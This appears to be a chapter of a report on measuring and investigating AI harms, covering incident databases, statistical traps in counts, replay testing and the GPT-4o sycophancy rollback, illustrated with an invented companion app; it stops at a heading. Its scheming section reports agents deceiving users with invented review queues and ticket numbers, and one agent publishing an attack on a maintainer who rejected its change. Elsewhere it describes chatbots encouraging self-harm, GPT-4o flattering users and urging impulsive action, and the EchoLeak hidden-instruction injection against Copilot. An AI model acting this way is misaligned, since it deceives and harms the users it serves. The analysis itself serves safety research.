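The developer in the invented example can ask C's users for permission to read their conversations, but a regulator, a journalist or another company planning a companion app has to rely on public information. Much of this ends up in *incident databases*, public collections of recorded AI harms. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), a non-profit project, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the first and 9,218 in the second, which also lists 5,312 "hazards", or events that could plausibly have led to harm. Much of the difference in incident counts comes from how the two databases collect cases.

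### How a case gets in

Anyone can send the AIID a report, usually a news article, which an editor then reviews. Under the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the editor records an incident if there was a specific event in which an identifiable AI system helped to cause harm or near-harm to someone, and at least one source supports the essential facts. Later articles about the same event are added to that record. A general risk or pattern with no identifiable event is recorded as an "issue" instead.

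Before counting a chatbot's false or offensive reply as an incident, editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) look for something more, such as a user who relied on the reply, repeated harmful exchanges or psychological injury. An event counts as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A bank employee stopping a transfer to a scammer using a cloned voice counts, but a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down usually doesn't. The AIID therefore can't show how often a product's own safeguards prevent harm.

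A few people contribute most of the reports in the AI Incident Database. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. The database's leaderboard credits one editor, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 reports. If Atherton stopped contributing for a while, the number of recorded AI harms would probably fall, even if just as many harms occurred.

The OECD's monitor relies on software instead. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

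1. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the events tagged with AI concepts, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label among them.
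4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm, using three of the articles.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD does not independently check whether the articles are accurate. Its monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. If a family sues a chatbot company a year after a death, the lawsuit may appear in the monitor as a second incident, whereas an AIID editor should add it to the original incident.

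Both databases depend on cases becoming public, since few laws require companies to report incidents and even fewer require them to publish them. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters a case must pass before it enters a database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise AI as a cause, and a record must survive. That record must reach somebody who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition of an incident.

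In the invented example, three users of C, the companion app, wrote to the developer. If the developer keeps their messages, their cases may have passed the first three filters, but they stop at the fourth unless the users also talk to a journalist, post their conversations or sue. Otherwise, a public database would have no record of any failure in C, even though the developer has three harm reports.

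A case must pass all six filters to reach the database, so a kind of case that is twice as likely as another to pass each filter is 64 times as likely to get in. Mengesha and colleagues think the most likely cases to get in are sudden, dramatic and clearly due to AI, with English-speaking victims who can make themselves heard. Their example is an American chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral. A case very unlikely to get in would be a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, and whose owner replaces it before anyone notices the pattern.

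### Three causes of a rising count

As with a developer's own harm reports, the expected number of recorded cases is the exposure times the failure rate times a probability, in this case the probability that a failure passes all six filters. Suppose C's traffic triples in a year, its developer halves the failure rate, and journalists become four times as likely to report a case. The expected number of recorded cases rises sixfold (3 × 0.5 × 4), although each conversation is half as dangerous. An outsider who sees only the count can't distinguish this from an app that has become six times as dangerous.

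Mengesha and colleagues' remedy starts with the fixed form of question that they call SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. The analyst then estimates exposure and harm separately for two periods, and calculates whether harm per use has risen or fallen. The two trends together give one of four labels:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
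| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The analyst should use direct measurements where they exist, combinations of partial sources where they don't, and expert judgement as a last resort. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no answer.

An incident database can be more reliable for trends than for totals, as long as it misses the same share of cases each year. If it misses 999 cases in 1,000 every year, the ratio between two years' counts is still right. But the share it misses may well change when a subject suddenly becomes news.

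### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

Suicide linked to chatbots is such a subject, and Mengesha and colleagues use it as their main test. They wanted to know in how many conversations each year a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when someone in the US sought its support for either.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIID entries that fully match the question | 2 | 12 |
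| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |
| Harms that a language model counted in the matching AIID entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| OECD entries that fully match | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases among them, without duplicates | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

Two of the 12 matches account for nearly all of the enormous harm count for 2025, because the language model gave every entry a range for the number of harms and added up the ranges. Both are articles about general patterns, not records of thousands of documented cases. One concerns an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, which does not measure how often a chatbot responded badly. The other concerns chatbot personas on several platforms that seemed designed to promote harms such as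 suicide. The remaining matches are six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and a third article about general patterns.

The individual cases tripled in both databases, but from very small numbers. If each of the AIID's eight cases had been equally likely to fall in either year, 2025 would have had at least six of them about 14% of the time. The researchers removed duplicates and general stories from the OECD monitor's 77 matches, which left three cases, so the raw count is nearly useless here.

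For a better estimate, Mengesha and colleagues started with ChatGPT's weekly user count, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed that 18% of these users were in the US and used web traffic to estimate how many people used other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US users across all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to every chatbot and added up the months to get the 4 million and 12 million conversations.

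They then used OpenAI's published tests to estimate that ChatGPT's default model responded badly in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They multiplied the number of conversations each month by that month's share and got 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The number of bad responses rose by a factor of about 1.7 while the number of conversations tripled. Harm per conversation therefore fell by almost half, from 60% to about 33%, so the label is "Mitigating". After allowing for rough guesses about the errors in all four estimates, the researchers gave this label a weight of 58.6% and "Escalating" a weight of 9.8%. The remaining 31.6% was unclassifiable.

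Those weights treat the errors in the four estimates as independent, but the harm estimates were made from the exposure estimates. If the researchers counted twice as many users as there are, the harm and exposure estimates both double and their ratio stays the same. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results and on whether they apply to other chatbots. Even if no other company's chatbot had improved, the 2025 figure would have been roughly 44%, assuming OpenAI had about 60% of the market late that year. The finding of a decline is therefore fairly reliable even if the results don't apply to other chatbots. The 2.4 million figure is less reliable, and probably too high, because OpenAI ran its tests on conversations it described as challenging.

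The two databases contributed almost nothing to this result. They set a minimum of two harms for 2024, when the estimate was 2.4 million. Mengesha and colleagues accept that measuring such private harms requires surveys and companies' own data. They also note that the average may hide differences between products. Character.AI, a companion service popular with teenagers, grew from 28 to 45 million monthly users over the same period, and OpenAI's tests don't show whether Character.AI's characters became safer. A parent whose child uses Character.AI could therefore take little reassurance from a "Mitigating" label for all chatbots.

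### A fivefold rise in reports of scheming

Researchers can find incidents without waiting for journalists to report them. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts in which people shared conversations with AI systems. They looked for "scheming", which they define as covertly pursuing goals that users or developers did not intend, and for related behaviour that was either covert or contrary to instructions, but not both.

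Their search terms matched 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. An inexpensive language model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9 for strength of evidence, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. On a test set of 52 posts, its scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

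| | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents with credible evidence | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

The comparison makes it unlikely that incidents rose only because people talked more about scheming. If the talk had increased but was otherwise the same as before, incidents should have risen about 1.7-fold, as discussion did. Chance is not a plausible explanation either, since the statistical tests gave p-values below one in a billion.

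But the mix of people posting may have changed. Suppose that people who use AI agents at work include solid evidence in 2% of their posts about scheming, and everyone else does so in 0.1%. If agent users went from writing 5% of these posts to writing 26%, the share with solid evidence would triple, from about 0.2% to 0.6%. This would match the increase that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found, even if no agent had become more likely to scheme. Several new agents came out during those five months, so such a change is quite possible. The researchers list more capable models, wider use of agents and changes in reporting as possible causes. They had no count of the interactions in which an agent could have schemed but didn't.

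The individual cases are more informative than the trend. In the highest-scoring case, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected an agent's proposed change, and the agent then published a blog post accusing the maintainer of prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which contained no explicit direction to do anything like this. In another case, Grok told a user over several months about nonexistent review queues, ticket numbers and ways to reach human staff. ChatGPT had deceived Allan Brooks in much the same way when he tried to report his own case, so the problem isn't limited to one company's model.

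Most of the 698 incidents were less striking, and 516 received the minimum score of 5. Some incidents may be based on fake screenshots. X also attracts many software professionals, so the collection probably contains too many coding agents and too few companion apps. Still, the AIID had recorded only a small fraction of these incidents, so someone who consulted it alone would have had little idea that agents were doing such things outside the laboratory.

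### Harms without an event

Searching more widely doesn't help much with a harm that has no particular date. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC, another public collection, and 47 from the AIID. Where the reports allowed it, they gave each incident one code for the main harm to the individual child.

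Sexualisation was the most common specific harm, with 316 incidents, many of them involving fake nude images. Compulsive use accounted for 79 incidents and self-harm for 69. Jiao and colleagues warn against reading these counts as a ranking of the harms AI does to children. A fake nude image has a date, a victim and often a police report, whereas a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot may have none of these, and the family may think of it as a phase.

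One of the researchers' cases shows how harm from over-reliance on a chatbot does get recorded. A fourteen-year-old spent months in a close relationship with a character on Character.AI and then died by suicide. The researchers coded the harm as loss of life, because that was the reported outcome, and recorded the earlier over-reliance under a separate code for the type of failure. If the boy had become just as dependent but survived, there might have been no news story and therefore no incident record.

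The AIID's rules make this worse. The first of its five questions is whether there was a specific event, so an editor who follows them will reject a true account of gradual harm unless it contains an identifiable episode. This is sensible for a catalogue of events, but it means that C could make hundreds of people lonelier without producing an eligible case.

The study also bears on whether the model or the deployment is at fault. Jiao and colleagues attributed 779 of the 1,331 incidents mainly to how people or organisations deployed, governed or relied on a system, and 196 to the model's own technical failures. The exact split is uncertain because their coders agreed only moderately on these categories and the reports often lacked technical details. A journalist can see that a school let an AI system summon armed police, but it is much harder to find a bug in the software that manages a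 chatbot's memory from the outside.

### Phases instead of rates

Epidemiologists also work with late and incomplete reports, and they often describe an outbreak by its phase when they can't measure its rate. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose six phases for a type of AI incident:

| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded a case, which may only mean that nobody has detected one |
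| Rare occurrence | Cases appear now and then |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Cases grow faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Cases stay at a high level relative to use |
| Endemic, mitigated | Cases continue, but are fewer and less severe relative to use |
| Rare, mitigated | Cases are infrequent and mild, and controls are working |

A type of incident can also return to an earlier phase, for instance when a safeguard stops working. Serious harm from C would be in the first phase in the public record, since the developer has not shared C's three reports.

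To help decide on a phase, Abraham and colleagues correct the incident counts for reporting delays, divide them by a measure of use and adjust for media attention. Each correction introduces problems. Their data on self-driving cars cover 75 incidents over more than ten years, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. If delays followed an exponential curve with that average, only about 8% of last month's incidents would be in the database today. The true share is probably higher, because a few very late reports can raise the average. Without a correction for delays, the most recent months will look safer than they were.

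Measuring use is fairly easy for self-driving cars, because California publishes the miles they drive. For deepfakes, the researchers had to use the number of programmers who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving older bookmarks less weight. This is a poor measure of how many fake videos there are. The researchers also used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for media attention, but searches may rise because there are more deepfakes, in which case the adjustment would remove part of a real increase.

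Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models alone can't determine the phase. They want expert panels to decide, using the corrected counts as one source of information. They tested the idea on self-driving cars because companies that test them in California must report every collision, so those records are much more complete than the AIID's and can be compared with them.

They also describe how easily a judgement can gain unearned authority. An AIID blog post said deepfake fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline about fraud on an industrial scale ended with the words "study finds". Such coverage probably leads people to recognise and submit more cases, which raises the next count.

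### Comparing complaints without knowing use

Drug regulators often have poor figures for how many people took a drug. *Disproportionality analysis* lets them compare products using only the reports, by checking whether one kind of complaint makes up an unusually large share of the complaints about one product.

Suppose a database holds 40 reports about one companion app and 1,200 about other chatbots:

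| Invented counts | Self-harm | Other complaints | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Other products | 60 | 1,140 | 1,200 |

Self-harm makes up 30% of the reports about the app and 5% of the reports about the others. Dividing the first by the second gives a *proportional reporting ratio* of 6. The usual approximate 95% interval is

exp(ln 6 ± 1.96 × √(1/12 − 1/40 + 1/60 − 1/1,200))

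or about 3.5 to 10.2, so chance alone is a poor explanation. There are variants. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* defines the ratio the other way round, as the app's share of all self-harm reports divided by its share of all other reports, which gives about 7. The *reporting odds ratio* compares 12/28 with 60/1,140 and gives about 8.1.

The method is useful because exposure cancels out. If three times as many people used the app, both the 12 and the 28 should triple, and the ratio would still be 6. It would also stay at 6 if the app's users became three times as likely to complain about everything. This helps with one of the main difficulties in the invented example, where C's users may be more willing to write in than A's.

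It doesn't help if they become more willing to report one kind of problem. In each of these cases, the app's effect on self-harm is exactly the same as before:

| What changes | Self-harm reports about the app | Share for other products | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 of 40 | 5% | 6 |
| Press coverage brings in 20 more self-harm reports | 32 of 60 | 5% | 10.7 |
| A price rise brings in 100 unrelated complaints instead | 12 of 140 | 5% | 1.7 |
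| The company fixes faults behind 20 of the other complaints | 12 of 20 | 5% | 12 |
| A scandal elsewhere brings in 180 self-harm reports about another chatbot | 12 of 40 | 17.4% | 1.7 |

The price rise is enough to hide the signal, because the 95% interval around 1.7 runs from about 0.9 to 3.1 and an analyst could no longer rule out that the app is like the others. The company that fixes its billing page, by contrast, appears to have doubled its self-harm problem.

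A ratio of 6 is therefore a reason to read the 12 reports, but it doesn't mean that the app is six times as likely to harm someone. To check whether publicity is responsible, an analyst can repeat the calculation using only reports that arrived before the first article, and can compare the app with other companion apps instead of all chatbots. The AIID is too small for such comparisons, with six individual self-harm cases for all chatbots in 2025. A developer's own support inbox would be a better place to try them.

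OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts news stories from the OECD's incident monitor into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. A theme's share can fall while the problem grows. If stories about child safety doubled from 100 to 200 a year while all other stories rose from 900 to 2,800, child safety's share would drop from 10% to under 7%.

### What a recorded case proves

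A single well-documented case can show that a failure is possible. For example, a genuine transcript of a companion app with long-term memory encouraging a user's delusion shows that such apps can do this. A similar case at another company would give C's developer reason to take its own three reports more seriously, even before it has read the transcripts. The case might also suggest what to test, such as conversations that continue for months or users under 18.

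How much the developer can learn about the circumstances of an incident depends on who investigated it. A court filing may include long stretches of conversation, but most records consist of news stories. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 AIID incidents and found that companies rarely supply the missing details. After the AIID began to collect official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents had one. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) treats some uncertainty about the cause, extent and severity of incidents as unavoidable. For a failure that occurs only in some deployments, the missing details are often the ones that matter most, such as the model version, the system prompt and the contents of the memory. Even a product's name doesn't reliably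 identify the model, because the company may have replaced the model behind it several times.

Recorded cases also set a minimum for how many occurred. If a database contains six separate, confirmed suicides in which a chatbot encouraged the person, there were at least six. Confirmation matters because the AIID records allegations and does not rule on them. A careful analyst would remove duplicates, safety tests and general stories before counting, as Mengesha and colleagues did when they reduced 77 entries to three cases.

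No one can turn this minimum count of incidents into a failure rate without knowing both the exposure and how likely an incident is to be included, and outsiders seldom know either. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of the bias in coverage. A company with many incidents may just have many products or a name that journalists recognise.

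An empty record is even weaker evidence. If one serious failure in 1,000 reaches a public database, then by the rule of three, finding no cases is compatible with as many as 3,000 failures. C has about 60,000 conversations a year, so up to 5% of them could have failed in a year with no public incidents.

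## From a serious report to a decision

The developer can't learn what happened in C, the companion app, from public records, so it has to check its own three reports. In one of them, invented like the rest of the example, a user's sister writes that the app agreed with her brother that his neighbours were spying on him and told him to stop taking his medication. He was in hospital four days after he stopped.

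The developer needs to know whether the app wrote this, what made it do so and whether it contributed to his illness. The developer will probably have to act before it has all the answers, and it can't count on automatic monitoring to find such cases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

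### The records an investigation needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out which records an investigator should have and sorts causes into three types. System factors include training and the system prompt. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the model receives. "Cognitive errors" are visible flaws such as overlooking or misreading an input. All three could apply to the brother's case. Training might have rewarded agreement, the app might have saved a note that he hates being contradicted, and the model might have missed the link between his suspicions and his medication.

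| Record | What it could settle in the brother's case |
|---|---|
| Transcript with times | Whether the app wrote the sentence, and whether he stopped his medication before or after it |
| System prompt and his own messages | Whether anyone had asked for a role-play |
| Memory file as it stood that day | Whether a saved note pushed the model to agree |
| Exact model version and settings | Which model to replay, and with how much randomness |
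| Change log | Whether an update had gone out shortly before |
| Harness logs | Whether the software dropped earlier messages |
| Tool logs and the state of each tool | Whether a search gave the model false information |

Without these records, different causes can look the same from outside. Ezell and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email with hidden instructions make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal private data. Public accounts don't establish whether the model mistook the instructions for a user's request or recognised them as foreign and obeyed anyway. The model's written reasoning might show which happened, though it isn't always a faithful record.

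Logs may be deleted before a report arrives. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its policies. If the sister writes in after six weeks, a developer with a similar default may no longer have the logs to check. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer in settings where incidents are more likely or more severe, which would include C. The current memory file can't replace a saved copy, because the app may have rewritten it many times since the incident.

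### Borrowing tests from medicine

Doctors who suspect a drug reaction have much the same problem, and many of them use the Naranjo scale, a list of ten questions with points for each answer. Seven of the questions translate fairly directly:

| Question about the drug | Points | Equivalent question about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reaction come after the drug? | +2 if yes, −1 if no | Did the failure appear only after the app saved the note? |
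| Did it improve when the patient stopped? (*dechallenge*) | +1 if yes | Does the failure go away without the note? |
| Did it return when the patient restarted? (*rechallenge*) | +2 if yes, −1 if no | Does it come back with the note? |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 if yes, +2 if no | Does anything else in the context produce it alone? |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 if yes, +1 if no | Does a harmless note of the same length produce it? |
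| Was it worse at a higher dose? | +1 if yes | Do more notes of this kind make it more frequent? |
| Is there objective evidence? | +1 if yes | Does the transcript show it? |

A total of 9 or more counts as "definite", 5 to 8 as "probable", 1 to 4 as "possible" and anything lower as "doubtful". The other three questions concern earlier reports, the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's past reactions.

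Rechallenge, or giving a patient a suspect drug again, may be dangerous, but a developer can restore a memory file and replay a conversation in private without hurting anyone. If every test pointed to the saved note, the note would score 10 as the cause of the reply.

On the same scale, the evidence that the reply put the brother in hospital is much weaker. Suppose he fell ill after the reply (+2) and recovered after giving up the app (+1), but had been ill like this before he ever used it (−1). The total is 2, or "possible". If he had never been ill like this before and nothing else could explain the illness, the total would be 5, or "probable". Nobody would test this by having him use the app again, because it could harm him. The scale was designed for drugs, so its labels shouldn't count for much here, but a developer can clearly be sure that its app wrote something dangerous and still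 not know whether the reply caused the harm.

The question about other causes is also hard to answer consistently. Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, compared AI-assisted scores with expert ones for 1,562 drug-event pairs. The scores matched on that question 85.4% of the time, but mostly because one answer was much more common than the rest. Agreement was only 0.27 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. A junior assessor worked on both sets, which may have inflated even that figure.

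### Why one clean replay proves little

To replay the brother's conversation, the developer loads the saved records, stops just before the reported reply and lets the model write it again. If the new reply is sensible and tells the brother to call his doctor, that alone would not be enough to close the case.

If the model fails in 0.5% of such replies, a single replay will be clean 99.5% of the time, so one clean replay is hardly evidence against the report. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 3/0.005, or 600, replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

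| Failure rate in the replayed context | Chance that a single replay is clean | Replays needed for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 90% | 29 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 598 |
| 0.05% | 99.95% | 5,990 |

The right row depends on how failures are spread across C. An average rate of 0.5% could mean that every conversation has a 0.5% chance of failing, or that 1 conversation in 100 has a context in which the model fails half the time. In the second case, the brother's context is almost certainly one of the bad ones, since it produced a report, and five replays would probably be enough to reproduce the failure. The developer should start with a few dozen replays. If none of them fails, the developer has ruled out a context that fails often, but not a rare failure that could happen to anyone.

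The replays also have to vary as real replies do, because language models normally choose each token partly at random. If an engineer turns the randomness off, the most likely reply will come up over and over, and the engineer will learn little more from 600 replays than from one. The harness must also match the deployment's, as Anthropic found when its staff couldn't reproduce the Claude Code faults at first.

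### Changing one condition at a time

Suppose the developer does see the failure, in about 10% of replays. It can now look for the gate, meaning the conditions that have to be present, by changing one thing at a time and replaying the conversation 45 times after each change. These results are invented:

| Change to the brother's context | Failures in 45 replays |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Saved note removed | 0 |
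| Saved note replaced by a harmless one | 0 |
| Earlier messages cut, leaving only the last ten | 0 |
| A's system prompt instead of C's | 4 |
| Previous version of the model | 6 |
| Everything restored | 4 |

The failure seems to occur only when the note is present and the conversation is long. The system prompt and the model version make no visible difference, since the differences between 4, 5 and 6 failures are well within chance. So going back to the previous model would probably not have helped the brother.

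The developer found both necessary conditions by starting from a context that fails and taking things away, since removing either condition stopped the failure. It would have found neither if it had started from A's healthy setup and added one thing at a time, because neither the note nor the long conversation is enough alone. Taking things away can also miss causes. If two saved notes could each cause the failure, removing either one would leave the other in place, and neither would appear to be a cause. Testing every combination avoids both problems, but five conditions that can each be on or off make 32 combinations.

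The developer also needs enough replays for each change. With 29 replays, a change that makes no difference still has about a 5% chance of producing no failures, and across five such changes there is a 21% chance that at least one wrongly looks like the cause. With 45 replays each, that chance falls to about 4%. Even after 45 replays without a failure, the true failure rate could still be above 6%, so a proposed fix needs a much longer run before anyone relies on it.

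### When to act

All this takes time, and C's users are still talking to the app. Suppose that restricting C when nothing is wrong costs 1 unit, in lost usefulness and annoyed users, and that leaving a real failure alone costs 50. Let p be the probability that the failure is real. Restricting C then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × 50. The developer should restrict C if

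50p > 1 − p, or p > 1/51

which is about 2%. More generally, if a needless restriction costs c and a missed failure costs L, the threshold is c/(c + L). With a missed failure at 10 it would be 9%, and at 500 it would be 0.2%.

Restricting the app is justified if the developer thinks there is more than a 2% chance that the sister is right about it. Someone who gave such a failure a 1% chance beforehand and then applied even the modest likelihood ratio of 18 would be at about 15%, far above the threshold. The developer would be right to impose restrictions at 15%, even though 17 out of 20 of them would turn out to be needless.

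A restriction isn't the only option. In this comparison, the developer pays for each measure whether or not the failure is real, and each measure prevents only part of the harm:

| Invented costs for one month | Cost of the measure | Harm prevented | Expected total cost if p = 0.5% | If p = 2% | If p = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep monitoring | 0 | 0% | 0.25 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| Warn C's users | 0.1 | 20% | 0.30 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
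| Turn off long-term memory in C | 1 | 90% | 1.03 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Roll back the model everywhere | 40 | 95% | 40.0 | 40.1 | 40.4 |

Monitoring is the best option in the table below a probability of about 1%, a warning is best between 1% and 2.6%, and turning off the memory is best above that. The figure for warnings is a guess and may be too optimistic, because a man who trusts the app more than his doctor may not pay much attention to a banner. The full rollback takes a better model away from 995,000 conversations in A and B to protect 5,000 in C. The table also assumes that a rollback would work, but the replays give reason to doubt this.

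The comparison changes if A and B share the fault. In the earlier example of a bug in every product, only 3 of about 14 monthly failures were in C, so restricting C alone would have left most of the harm. This is one reason to look for the cause even after C is restricted.

### Watching for the failure to return

Suppose the developer changes how C saves notes, finds no failures in several hundred replays and turns the memory back on. The developer expects about one mistaken harm report from C every two months even if the fix has worked, and two reports a month if it hasn't.

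A significance test with a threshold of p < 0.05 has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if it is run once, at a time chosen in advance. Someone who runs the test every time a report arrives, on all the reports since the restart, has about a 20% chance of raising a false alarm over a year. A single report in the first three days would be enough to trigger the alarm.

A *sequential test* allows for repeated looks. The developer keeps a running likelihood ratio for "the fix failed" against "the fix worked". With these rates, after k reports in t days it is

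4ᵏ × e^(−0.05t)

Each report multiplies the ratio by 4, and each day lowers it by about 5%. The alarm goes off if the ratio reaches 20, which takes three reports within 23 days or four within 51. If the fix worked, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1 in 20, however often the developer looks. This is because the ratio then averages 1 whenever the developer chooses to stop, and reaching 20 more than 1 time in 20 would push that average above 1. After 60 days with no reports, the ratio is about 1 to 20, which is good evidence that the fix worked, provided that people are still as willing to report.

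This protection makes the test slow. If the fix failed, the ratio would take about three months on average to reach 20, and by then about six more people would have reported harm. That is too long to wait before turning off a memory feature. If the developer thought there was a 1% chance that the fix had failed when it turned the memory back on, one report in the first two weeks would raise that probability back above 2%. The developer could then pause the memory again and save the stricter threshold of 20 for drastic steps, such as withdrawing C for good. Pausing so readily will produce many false alarms, but each one does little harm.

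The developer should restart the test after each update. Otherwise, months without incident under the old version would count as evidence that the new one is safe.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI faced a decision like this in April 2025, before it released an update to GPT-4o. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training.

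The automated tests and the A/B test generally looked good, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but the testers didn't name it as the problem, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of its pre-launch checks. OpenAI later said it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of subjective doubts alone, and it went ahead with the launch.

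The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about a day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

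In that first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It later added that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have tipped the model into flattery. Adding one condition at a time to a healthy setup can miss a combined effect in the same way. The ratings probably made things worse, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes also weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

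A full rollback would be a poor choice for C, but it made sense here because the new model flattered people in general, so there was no single deployment to restrict. OpenAI also took the quick, partial measure before the thorough one.

Afterwards, the company promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality. It would do so on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for flattery before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced this one because it expected few people to notice.

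The threshold gives a reason for this promise. Delaying an update means users wait a few weeks for a slightly better model. If releasing a harmful update is ten times as bad as that delay, OpenAI should delay whenever the chance of a serious fault is above 9%. The testers' doubts could therefore matter even if they were usually wrong. But the published story is about a case in which they were right. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. If testers had felt that something was off about all five, their unease would have been much weaker evidence of a fault.

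### The case against acting on anecdotes

People who read the sister's letter may overestimate how likely the failure is, because a man in hospital is upsetting and easier to picture than thousands of people who had a pleasant chat. They would then count the severity twice, once in p and once in the harm from a missed failure. With a threshold of 2%, a developer that acts on every case just above it will be wrong about 49 times in 50. If it has hundreds of deployments, it could often take useful features away from people who were doing fine.

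Those people may have a lot to lose. In Shoshani and colleagues' trial, the loneliest students benefited most from a therapy chatbot. Thousands of users protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Some of C's users may have no other conversation all day. A developer that withdraws the app because of three letters might harm more people than it protects, and it would probably never hear from the people it harmed.

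The best reply to the worry about anecdotes is to make the restriction less harmful. Suppose that withdrawing C altogether would do 10 units of harm if nothing were wrong. The threshold for withdrawing it is then 10/60, or 17%, so a developer who thinks there is a 15% chance of a real problem should not do it. That developer clearly should turn off the memory, which would do only 1 unit of harm. If the developer could block only notes about medication or about whom the user distrusts, the harm would be 0.2 units and the threshold would fall to 0.4%. The worry about anecdotes is therefore a good argument against drastic measures, but a weak one against narrow measures that the developer can undo next week.

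The reply has limits, because a restriction that is reversible for the developer may not be for the user. Someone whose companion suddenly forgets a bereavement may not be comforted to hear that the memory may return in two weeks. Temporary restrictions also tend to stay, since no one gets blamed for leaving them in place. The developer can guard against this by setting an end date when it imposes the restriction and writing down which results would lift it early, such as 600 clean replays with the new memory software.

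The developer could also reduce the influence of a vivid story by having one person estimate p from the counts and replay results before reading the letters, and having someone else judge how bad the harm would be.

### What the law requires

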